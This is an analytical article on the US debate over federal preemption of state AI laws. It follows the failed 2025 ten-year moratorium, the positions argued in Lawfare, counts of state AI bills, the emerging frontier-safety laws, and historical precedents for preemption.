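# Lawfare on federal preemption of state AI laws, from the 2025 moratorium to the bills of 2026

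## Lawfare, preemption and the 2025 moratorium

In the United States, both Congress and the states can make laws on artificial intelligence. Congress can also bar the states from regulating it, wholly or in part, which is called preemption. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate struck the proposal on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of preemption then tried other routes, including an executive order in December 2025 and draft federal laws in 2026.

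Contributors to Lawfare have argued over each of these attempts. Lawfare describes itself as a non-profit multimedia publication on "Hard National Security Choices", and the Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution. With the University of Texas School of Law, it also produces Scaling Laws, a podcast on AI law and policy that Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025) launched in *Lawfare Presents* the day after the Senate vote. Lawfare calls its analysis non-partisan. Its pieces on preemption are signed and disagree with one another, so they are best read as their authors' views. Several argue for preemption, while one on GAAIA, a 2026 House draft, praised the draft's safety rules but called it "net-negative as written" because of how much state law it would displace.

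Two of the editors recur throughout. Kevin Frazier was an assistant professor at St. Thomas University College of Law when he first held a fellowship at Lawfare. By July 2025 he was a senior editor at Lawfare and had moved to a fellowship on AI and law at the University of Texas. In autumn 2026 Lawfare listed him as director of the Texas law school's AI programme. He is also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists him as an adjunct research fellow in *Kevin Frazier*. Alan Rozenshtein joined the University of Minnesota as a visiting professor in 2017 and earned tenure in 2024, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Alan Rozenshtein*. During the moratorium fight he was Lawfare's research director and a senior editor. He has since gone on leave from Minnesota to work at the AI company Anthropic,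 according to his Lawfare author page, *Alan Z. Rozenshtein*. An episode description from May 2026, Lawfare's *Rapid Response* (2026), still listed only his Minnesota and Lawfare posts, so he seems to have done his 2024 and 2025 writing before the move.

Frazier and Rozenshtein each argued for preemption with a co-author from outside Lawfare. Frazier wrote with Adam Thierer, who in 2025 was a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Rozenshtein wrote with Dean Ball, who by May 2026 was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and had earlier advised the White House on AI policy. Helen Toner, a guest on the first Scaling Laws episode, was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology at the time.

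### Preemption, and how a moratorium differs from a standard

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, under which valid federal law overrides contrary state law. To be valid, a federal law must be based on a power the Constitution gives Congress, which for AI is mainly the power to regulate interstate commerce.

In express preemption, the simplest kind, a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces, and lawsuits are then about what the wording means. Courts can also infer preemption where Congress was silent. They find field preemption when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, and they set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one, for example because nobody could obey both. Field preemption was not a serious prospect for AI in 2025 because there was so little federal AI regulation, so anyone who wanted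 to displace state AI laws needed Congress to preempt them expressly.

Congress can block state AI laws with a federal standard or a moratorium. With a federal standard, Congress writes a rule, such as a duty on the largest AI developers to report safety incidents, and bars the states from adding to it. A moratorium temporarily bars state rules without replacing them with a federal one. Sullivan (2025), in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*, argued that the House text was therefore not really preemption. The Tenth Amendment objection to the moratorium also starts from the lack of a federal rule.

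The moratorium's defenders saw the gap as temporary and useful. Frazier and Thierer wanted a pause so that Congress could act before more state bills piled up. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gave a more political reason at a House hearing the day before the vote. According to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, he blamed state legislatures for the failure of a federal privacy law the year before. He said state lawmakers feel "creative ownership" of their own frameworks, and the more of them they build, the more strongly they will resist a national one. This does happen, and privacy is a fair example, but it only justifies a pause if Congress uses the time, which the moratorium did not oblige it to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained in an op-ed quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to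 Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* that the country would get "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

Five state measures come up again and again in the debate:

- California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- California's SB 53, its narrower successor, deals mainly with transparency about safety practices. Newsom signed it in 2025.
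- Colorado's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that build or use AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring, with the aim of preventing discrimination.
- New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Amendments brought it close to SB 53.
- Illinois's AISMA is a later measure on frontier-model safety, and matters mostly for the federal drafts of 2026.

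Only the Colorado law had been enacted when the moratorium appeared. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, interpreted the House wording as aimed at laws like Colorado's and safety proposals like SB 1047 in *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws*.

### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee published its draft ahead of a committee session on 13 May 2025, as part of the budget reconciliation bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end a filibuster. It was therefore the only way Republicans could hope to pass a moratorium without Democratic votes, but using it also caused most of the redrafting that followed.

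Section 43201 of the committee print from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) first gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its information technology. It then set out the moratorium, under which no state or locality "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years from enactment (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, 2025).

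The moratorium would have let states keep passing AI laws but barred them from enforcing those laws, old or new. The Markup (2025) counted more than 20 laws in California alone that the state could no longer have enforced.

Under the moratorium's exceptions, a state could keep laws whose main purpose and effect was to clear obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and procurement for it. It could also keep laws that treated AI like everything else. It could not impose requirements specifically on AI, whether about design, performance, documentation, liability or tax, so it could address a harm peculiar to AI only with a law written for something else. According to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* (2025), ordinary anti-discrimination and consumer protection law would survive, as would rules for a state's own use of AI, but the moratorium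 would block rules requiring chatbots to disclose what they are and bans on setting rents by algorithm. Obernolte relied on this distinction when critics objected that the bill would leave consumers unprotected, saying that if a consumer law did not target AI specifically, "the states will be free to do that".

The ban changed in two ways before the floor vote. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it now covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". It also no longer applied to state laws that carried criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

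The new verbs probably changed little, since "otherwise regulating" covers whatever "limiting" and "restricting" miss. The commerce phrase tied the ban more visibly to Congress's constitutional power and might have spared some purely local systems. The criminal exemption mattered more, because a state could still prosecute someone for making an abusive deepfake, though it could not fine a company for failing to document a hiring model. The exemption also created an odd incentive for legislatures to preserve AI rules by making violations crimes.

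The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 to 214. Taxes and spending dominated the debate, so the vote is very weak evidence of what House members thought about AI.

### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

In the Senate the moratorium ran into the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions out of a reconciliation bill if they do not affect the budget or if their budgetary effect is merely incidental to another policy aim. A ban on enforcing state law looks like a clear example of such a provision. The House version had some connection to the budget through its $500 million for the Commerce Department, and proponents argued that state AI rules might interfere with spending that money well. MultiState noted that some observers were sceptical of this argument.

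Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, sought a stronger basis for the moratorium and chose broadband funding. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, is a $42.45 billion federal fund for state broadband networks. Cruz's text of 5 June added $500 million to it for AI infrastructure and, as Roll Call (2025) described it, made a state's eligibility depend on pausing its AI regulation. This changed the moratorium, in form, from a flat prohibition to an offer that a state could decline.

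How free a state would be to decline the moratorium depended on which money it could lose, and readers of the drafts disagreed about that. Commerce had already committed the original $42.45 billion to the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025), the 5 June text would have let the department take that money back from states that regulated AI companies. Later in the month Cruz renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, approved it. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Axios (2025) that the pause still covered the entire fund. Cruz maintained that only the new $500 million was at stake, but Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium,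 Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) put the difference between their readings at $40 billion.

One critical analysis, on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee, noted that after money is committed to a state, the state must still pass it on to the broadband companies that do the building. On this reading, the new language blocked that step for every project until the state certified that it was complying with the pause, even if the state wanted none of the new money. The analysis used the example of Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and AI laws, including one on mental-health chatbots.

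The Utah figure illustrates how much money was at stake in the dispute. If Commerce had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions as the original fund, Utah would have received a little under $4 million. A state might well give that up to keep its chatbot law, but hardly any would give up $317 million, so an offer on those terms would have worked much like the ban it replaced.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, studied the text that Cruz released on 25 June and sided with the critics. It argued that the agency running BEAD would have had many tools for pressing states to comply, regardless of the formal limits. It also quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees the fund, as saying that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI". That is a strange description of an optional condition on $500 million, and an inaccurate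 one, because the bill contained no standard. The parliamentarian asked the committee to clarify the language.

### The five-year compromise and the vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected to the moratorium since May because she did not want to lose her state's law protecting musicians' voices and likenesses from AI copies. In the last days of June, she and Cruz agreed on a new version. The draft from her office cut the moratorium to five years and applied it to states "to which funds made available under subsection (b)(5)(A) are obligated", meaning those that took a share of the new money. On its face, this was closer to Cruz's account of the bill than the earlier drafts were.

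The compromise also widened the exemptions, naming laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, unfair or deceptive practices, and rights in a person's name, image and voice. A state could take the money and keep enforcing these laws, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

That condition could have undone much of the exemption. A law that addresses a danger from chatbots will burden chatbots more than other products, and a company could call that disproportionate. Whether a burden is "undue" is also a matter of judgment. A state would have had to accept the money before finding out in court, perhaps years later, whether it had kept its child-safety law.

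Blackburn withdrew from the deal within days. In a statement that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) quoted, she said that until Congress had passed its own preemptive laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can’t block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She had told a Senate hearing nearly the same thing in May. She objected to the order of events and wanted Congress to pass the federal law before limiting the states.

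She then joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99–1 on 1 July, during a 27-hour run of votes that Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, described in detail. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against, and Cruz voted to strike his own provision.

For that reason the tally is a poor measure of how many senators opposed the policy. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so four Republicans were enough to remove the moratorium. Blackburn and Collins were sponsoring the amendment, and MultiState had already listed Josh Hawley, Rick Scott, Ron Johnson and John Cornyn among the Republicans with concerns. Most likely, the moratorium was a few votes short once Blackburn withdrew her support, and its remaining supporters saw no point in going on record for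 a measure that would fail.

The opposition was still broad. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states. But the opponents did not all want the same thing. The National Conference of State Legislatures complained that the moratorium "undermines cooperative federalism", an objection that would apply to many federal standards too. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" and objected to the lack of a national policy, which a federal standard would supply. Blackburn asked for preemptive federal legislation. The vote is good evidence that a bare moratorium could not get through the Senate in 2025, at least not in a budget bill whose authors were still rewriting it in the final week. Nobody offered the Senate a law that paired preemption with real federal rules, so the vote is poor evidence about such a law. Brett Guthrie,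 who chaired the House committee behind the original draft, still supported preemption after the vote, saying that "hopefully we’re gonna have to have state preemption in the end".

### Two Lawfare discussions of the defeat

The first episode of *Scaling Laws*, titled *The AI Moratorium Goes Down in Flames*, appeared on 2 July, with Frazier and Rozenshtein as hosts and Thierer and Toner as guests. Three of the four had argued in Lawfare for some form of preemption. The episode covered the procedural hurdles, confusing legislative language and political manoeuvring on the proposal's path to defeat (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). All three factors are evident in the record. The Byrd rule led senators to tie the moratorium to broadband funding. Nobody could agree on what the resulting text would cost, and the deal meant to rescue it fell apart at the last moment.

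They also discussed the Republican party's divisions over technology policy, which may be the more lasting cause. Procedure and drafting can be improved in a later attempt, but it is harder to resolve the disagreement between the White House, which wants fewer state AI laws, and 17 Republican governors, who want to keep theirs.

Chilson, Frazier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, looked back on the moratorium at the end of the year. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, recalled that by the end the provision looked much more like a spending condition than a ban on the states, and that it failed when a last-minute agreement fell through. Frazier attributed the outcome to a "quick vibe shift". That describes the final 48 hours well enough, but it leaves out the attorneys general, governors and senators who had been objecting for weeks.

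Rozenshtein was more interested in why Congress had done so little about AI in general. He leaned towards seeing its inaction as "a tacit approval of the current deregulatory environment", though he said most people blame dysfunction. Chilson largely agreed. Congress had held many hearings on AI, and it did legislate where there was broad agreement on a problem, as with the Take It Down Act of May 2025 on non-consensual intimate images. He said that "inaction is an outcome of the democratic process as much as legislation is". James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who has sponsored AI bills, thought the inaction was just how Congress treats technology. He pointed out that the main federal law on children's online privacy dates from 1998.

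Rozenshtein then noticed that his argument works in both directions. If silence means that Congress sees no AI problem serious enough to regulate, it also means that Congress sees no state-law problem serious enough to need "full-throated congressional preemption". This is a useful check on anyone who cites the inaction for only one side. But the argument may still read too much into silence. The House had passed a moratorium and the Senate had spent a month rewriting it, which suggests dissatisfaction with the status quo. A legislature can also do nothing because each faction prefers a different change and none has the votes.

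In November 2025, after the moratorium vote, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill, the Center for American Progress reported, but that effort also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

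## What the number and content of state AI bills show

Lawfare's argument about preemption began almost a year before the moratorium, with a California bill, SB 1047. By June 2024 the bill had passed the state Senate and was before the Assembly. It would have created a new state regulator for frontier models. Developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train would have had to give "reasonable assurance" under oath that those models could not cause a mass-casualty attack or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, found several faults in the bill but objected most to a state, rather than Congress, making the decision.

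### The case against state rules on models

Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California, with a $60 billion budget deficit and state salaries, could hire people able to oversee AI labs. They also doubted that state legislators could weigh national security without access to classified intelligence. They expected a patchwork of rules, because developers offer the same model nationwide and would have to satisfy every state that wrote its own. They thought the most fundamental problem was that, with most of the labs in California, its legislature could decide how much risk to accept on behalf of Americans who have no vote there.

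The staffing point favours the federal government only if it goes on to regulate. The patchwork and representation objections are more serious, but they describe different outcomes. If every company follows California's law, the result is a single national rule that most of the country had no part in writing, rather than a patchwork. Ball and Rozenshtein knew this had happened with car emissions, but replied that a standard reached this way might still be bad for American competitiveness. They also rejected waiting to see how burdensome state laws became, because companies commit money to AI years in advance.

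Their remedy was fairly narrow. They distinguished three levels of regulation:

- Model-level regulation covers AI models themselves, through licences, compulsory safety standards or approval before release. SB 1047 was an example.
- Use-level regulation covers particular applications, such as AI in classrooms, police departments or insurance.
- Conduct-level regulation consists of technology-neutral laws on behaviour, which apply whether or not someone used AI.

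They wanted Congress to limit preemption of state law to the model level as far as possible. They compared models to electrical outlets and mobile networks, which follow national standards, but thought states could reasonably differ over AI in hiring or customer service. They admitted that the levels overlap and that even a careful statute would displace some state rules on use and conduct.

They offered Congress three ways to do it. Congress could forbid state laws that hinder the distribution of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Licensing and developer liability are a poor fit for such models because the developer cannot control what others do with them. Congress could then add that any state provision burdening open models would be void for closed models too. This addition would probably account for most of the preemption, because nearly every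 model-level duty burdens open models somehow.

Congress could also reserve technical standards to federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). States could then not require a standard before the federal government did, except in their own purchasing. Or it could restrict state liability law to a rebuttable presumption that users are responsible for what they do with a model.

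None of this would require Congress to write its own safety rules. Ball and Rozenshtein called for a national strategy, but their proposal is closer to an indefinite moratorium on model-level state law than to a federal standard.

### Frazier and Thierer's wider target

Legislators introduced 1,000 AI bills between 1 January and 9 May 2025, almost eight a day, and the vast majority were in the states, according to *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025). Frazier and Thierer liked some of them, including bills to study AI and a Montana law protecting access to computing power. They also praised Utah's programme for companies that develop safeguards together with the state.

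They disliked model-level safety bills, such as SB 1047 or New York's RAISE Act, and bills against algorithmic discrimination, such as Colorado's act, which they thought treated new products as guilty until proven innocent. Both kinds of bill relied on terms like "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions", which courts in different states could interpret differently. They argued that large companies could cope with many such laws, but startups and open-source developers could not. They quoted Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's act while warning that a patchwork of similar laws would "deter competition".

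Frazier and Thierer wanted to preempt much more than Ball and Rozenshtein, who would have left AI in hiring to the states. They wanted few exceptions, mainly for a state government's own use of AI in policing and education. They were wary even of local bans on pricing algorithms, because the effects could spread. Yet by their own account, the leading discrimination bills came from a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states trying to agree on a uniform law. Even if that law was a bad one, an attempt at uniformity is an odd example of a patchwork.

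They said Congress could respond with express preemption or, if that proved too hard, a "learning period moratorium" on new AI rules. They cited older federal statutes as models for both. Their moratorium was milder than the House text that appeared days later because it would have let states go on enforcing existing laws. They called the details of any federal rules "secondary" to taking these powers away from the states.

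After the moratorium failed, Frazier largely returned to the Ball and Rozenshtein position. *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier 2025) separates "AI innovation", meaning the design, training and release of models, from "AI use" within a state. His draft statute, the UNITE-AI Act, would bar states from regulating innovation for three years. States could still regulate uses, including to prevent discrimination, provided they did not dictate how companies build models. In May, Frazier had made discrimination bills one of his two main targets.

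Frazier reasoned that labs do not train a separate model for each state, so a state that changes how a model is trained changes the product for everyone. He also complained that states call their laws experiments but rarely plan to measure or end them. Under his draft, a state could ask NIST for a waiver to enforce a rule on innovation if the rule expired within 18 months and the state collected data on its effects.

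Few state laws would qualify. The state would have to show that any changes to model development that its law required could be confined to that state, and Frazier's central argument is that companies usually cannot do this. NIST would also gain no power to write rules, so the draft has the same gap as the moratorium, though for a shorter time and fewer laws. The point about training applies much more to some laws than to others. A lab can publish a safety plan or report an accident without retraining a model, and these are the main duties that states have since imposed on frontier developers.

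### The state legislators' reply

Hester and Marcus (2025) responded to the House text in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees*, published ten days after Frazier and Thierer's article. Katie Fry Hester is a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. They adapted the piece from an open letter that seven other state legislators had co-signed.

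They mainly objected that Congress would block state law and offer nothing instead, even if AI caused measurable harm through, say, discriminatory lending. They said the moratorium would block laws on election deepfakes in twenty states, the Colorado act, and any law making developers liable for catastrophes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a pause would do no harm. But they exaggerated when they said the moratorium would undo "literally every bit" of state privacy legislation. The House text spared laws that treated AI like everything else, so ordinary privacy duties had a good chance of surviving, though special rules for automated decisions did not.

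They also cited an Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute poll in which 82 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI, and a Pew survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 67 percent doubted that government oversight would be sufficient or timely. These polls are evidence that people want regulation, but not that they want states to do it. They do create a problem for Ball and Rozenshtein, who thought California's caution might be unrepresentative and suggested that Congress had deliberately chosen not to regulate models. If Congress did make that choice, it may have been unrepresentative too.

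Hester and Marcus also thought the moratorium was probably unconstitutional under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not delegate to the federal government. The objection looks weak as they state it, because the Constitution does delegate power over interstate commerce, and a model that a company sells online in every state is clearly part of that commerce. The Supreme Court has also long allowed Congress to regulate local activity that affects a national market.

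A better version of the argument relies on the rule against commandeering, under which Congress may not order states to govern on its behalf. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make states take ownership of radioactive waste. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, sides with the states but concedes that the moratorium did not command them to do anything. Hung argues that stopping states from legislating, with no federal scheme in place, has much the same practical effect as commanding them.

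*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) supports Hung's argument more than the older cases do. Congress had forbidden states to authorise sports betting but had not made betting itself a federal crime, and the Court struck the law down. It saw no real difference between ordering a state to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one, and said that valid preemption must regulate private parties. The moratorium also addressed only the states. But the Court also explained that Congress could bar states from regulating air fares because doing so gave airlines a federal right to set their own. A court could have read the moratorium as giving AI companies a similar right, and would probably have upheld it. Congress could avoid most of the argument by pairing preemption with rules for companies.

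### Counting the bills

Frazier and Thierer's thousand was a fair count of bills introduced, and they said that not all would pass. The number that passed varies by source. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* covers the whole year and defines "AI-related" broadly. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, uses a Vanderbilt University database that ran to 11 August. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) gives New York University's count of enacted laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covers only bills that could directly or indirectly affect private AI development or deployment.

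| Count for 2025 | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState, AI-related bills | 1,208 | 144 |
| Winters and Weiland, to 11 August | 1,065 | 219 |
| Babwah Brennen, AI laws | not given | 159 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, bills affecting private AI | 210 | 20 |

Winters and Weiland count the most laws even though their count ends in August, so their database must use a broader definition of an AI bill than MultiState's. The 20 in the last row also includes bills that had passed but were awaiting signature.

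MultiState's breakdown is the most useful because it separates the laws by what they require. Of the 144 laws, 27 contained no mandates, 22 bound only the public sector, and 67 dealt with deepfakes. The remaining 28, about one for every 43 bills introduced, placed specific mandates on private developers or deployers. Most of those applied to only one profession or use. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the bills himself and estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* that no more than about 40 proposals a year matter for frontier AI development, and that most of those fail. Winters and Weiland cite Dean Ball as saying that only a few dozen of the thousand bills are substantive regulation.

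Winters and Weiland also wanted to show that AI lawmaking extended beyond big Democratic states. States that Trump won in 2024 accounted for 136 of the 219 bills signed. They passed about 30 percent of their 448 bills, against about 13 percent elsewhere. These figures are good evidence against the idea that Republican states were leaving AI alone, but weaker evidence against the prediction Winters and Weiland were rebutting, Adam Thierer's claim that California and New York would shape national policy. The data end before California enacted SB 53, and the totals count a bill creating a study committee the same as a safety law that binds every leading lab.

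States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, but by midyear they had enacted slightly fewer AI laws. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 bills were under consideration in June. By 1 July, Babwah Brennen had counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states, compared with 121 in 39 states at the same point in 2025.

The number of bills introduced is therefore a poor measure of the burden on a company. Even a few laws can be a heavy burden, depending on how many apply to the same company and whether it can comply with all of them at once.

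### Whether the patchwork appeared

State laws on frontier models have mostly not formed a patchwork. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois joined last, when its governor signed AISMA on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead described the Illinois statute as adding to an "emerging patchwork".

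The state laws differ in ways that support Skadden's description. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the Illinois fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

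But a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines, and neither of the other states forbids an audit. The differences add work, but a developer can still comply with all three states' laws. Frazier and Thierer had pictured labs searching for different auditors in different states to apply different metrics, but so far only one state requires an auditor.

These events fit Ball and Rozenshtein's worry about representation much better than their worry about fragmentation. Three Democratic-led states have, in effect, written the national rules on frontier safety. People elsewhere had no say in those rules, though their representatives in Congress could replace them whenever they agreed on something better.

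Protection against algorithmic discrimination, by contrast, weakened. Colorado postponed its 2024 act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026, applies only to automated technology used in consequential decisions. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it drops the original act's core duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. However, Holland & Knight (2026) noted that it voids contract clauses in which a company tries to shift liability for its own discriminatory use of such technology onto someone else. Babwah Brennen described 2026 as a near total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

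So one of the two kinds of law that Frazier and Thierer feared has largely disappeared without an act of Congress. State politics explains part of this. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that governors had vetoed or derailed the broader bills as too onerous and legislators had returned with more targeted ones. Federal pressure may explain some of the rest, since Colorado replaced its act after Trump's executive order and while a lawsuit against the act was under way.

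Chatbot laws are the best current example of a patchwork. Babwah Brennen counted 14 states that enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, eight of them under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human and some protection against self-harm and sexual content for minors. They differ on age checks and parental supervision, and Republican-backed bills are usually stricter on both. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup lobbying group Engine, singled out Georgia for not exempting chatbots built into other companies' platforms. But these laws largely regulate use, which Ball and Rozenshtein, and Frazier by September 2025, would mostly have left to the states.

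### What compliance costs

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have measured what state AI laws cost companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, published a review of the year's state legislation on 1 December. Its announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), warned that inconsistent laws can raise compliance costs but gave no amount.

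The commonly cited cost figures are weaker evidence than they look. The App Association (2025) cited compliance costs of 17 percent of the total cost of building a regulated AI system, but that figure comes from an EU-funded study, not from any American state law. Crenshaw (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quoted a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its act. That projection can't be checked because the act never took effect. CIO Dive reported that 65 percent of small businesses in a Chamber survey worried about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws, but the survey measured worry rather than actual costs, and the question covered privacy and technology laws as well as AI.

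The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, tried to estimate the work of complying with the RAISE Act by having leading language models read it. Their estimates for initial compliance ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or roughly the work of one full-time employee, which is trivial for a company training frontier models. The method is shaky, though. In AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, two models estimated that the first year of compliance with a California risk-assessment rule would take 400 to 580 hours, and a third estimated 90 to 250, while the official estimate was 120.

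Compliance costs could still be large for small firms, because a fixed legal bill takes a bigger share of a small company's revenue. Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back* points out that companies need not disclose compliance costs that are not material. The lack of figures is therefore weak evidence that the costs are low. But the main duties in the frontier laws fall on large developers, so the argument about startups has to rely on laws about chatbots or automated decisions.

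O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) have since argued, in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, that AI may soon do much compliance work itself, and suggested that some regulations should apply only once AI tools can reliably handle it. If they are right, obeying several similar laws should cost less, although automation would not help with laws that contradict each other. Better evidence may come in 2027, since the New York and Illinois frontier laws and Colorado's replacement act all take effect on 1 January.

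## What the history of earlier technologies shows

Because there is so little data on what state AI laws cost, both sides of the debate in Lawfare have relied on precedent. Frazier and Thierer cited four older statutes to show that Congress had previously overridden or paused regulation to help a new industry. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, reviewed a longer list of technologies in *AI Federalism* (2025) and concluded that Congress had never done anything like the moratorium. His article appeared in Lawfare on 24 November 2025, four days after congressional Republicans began trying to add preemption to the defence bill.

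### The statutes behind the case for preemption

Frazier and Thierer cited the Copyright Act of 1976 and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as examples of express preemption. The Copyright Act replaced state copyright protection with a detailed federal system, so it doesn't support removing state law first and settling the federal rules later.

They quoted a sweeping sentence from the telecommunications act, under which no state or local requirement may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from offering a telecommunications service. But Title 47 of the U.S. Code also preserves state rules on public safety, service quality and consumer rights, provided they don't favour one competitor over another. The sentence was aimed at exclusive franchises, which gave one company a monopoly on a state's local telephone service. According to the Justice Department's filing in *FCC v. Missouri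 Municipal League*, Congress abolished these franchises as part of a new federal regime to encourage competition. An AI law modeled on this one would stop a state from shutting a developer out of its market, but the state could still regulate that developer quite heavily.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is a closer match. It barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access, and from taxing electronic commerce more than once or at higher rates than other commerce. No federal tax replaced the barred taxes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* records that the ban was meant to last three years. Congress extended it eight times and made it permanent in 2016. Thirteen states that already taxed internet access could keep doing so at first, but Congress set their exemption to end in June 2020.

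This precedent does help Frazier and Thierer's case. Congress barred state action, put nothing in its place, and created a commission on electronic commerce at the same time, which is roughly what they meant by a learning period. But the ban covered only a few kinds of tax and left states free to regulate the internet in other ways. The precedent is also a warning that a temporary ban can become permanent.

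Frazier and Thierer's last example, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, is a pause on federal regulation, as they said. It stops the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing most safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft. It doesn't stop the states, which under Title 51 of the U.S. Code may even adopt launch rules stricter than the federal ones, as long as they are consistent with federal law. The act is therefore a precedent for a learning period but not for preempting state law.

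The spaceflight pause has a mixed record even as a learning period. Congress first set it at eight years and has since extended it to January 2028, about 23 years in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. In 2023 the FAA described the industry's progress on voluntary safety standards as "not as advanced as expected". An industry committee replied in 2025 that the pace suited an industry that had barely grown. The committee may be right, but a pause doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the time to learn. The spaceflight pause also lets the FAA step in after a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss, an exception the House moratorium lacked.

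### Bullock's cases

Bullock argued that Americans have always divided authority over an important technology gradually, with Congress, states, courts and agencies responding to problems as they appeared. His main example of deregulation is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Until then a federal board had controlled airlines' prices, routes and services, and states could regulate airlines too. By 1978 both levels of government had decades of experience with air travel. Congress gave up most of the federal control and barred state laws relating to "rates, routes, or services" so that states could not bring back the controls it had removed. It left in place state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning, pilot licences and much else. Bullock thought a ban on all state laws "regulating airplanes" would have been out of the question.

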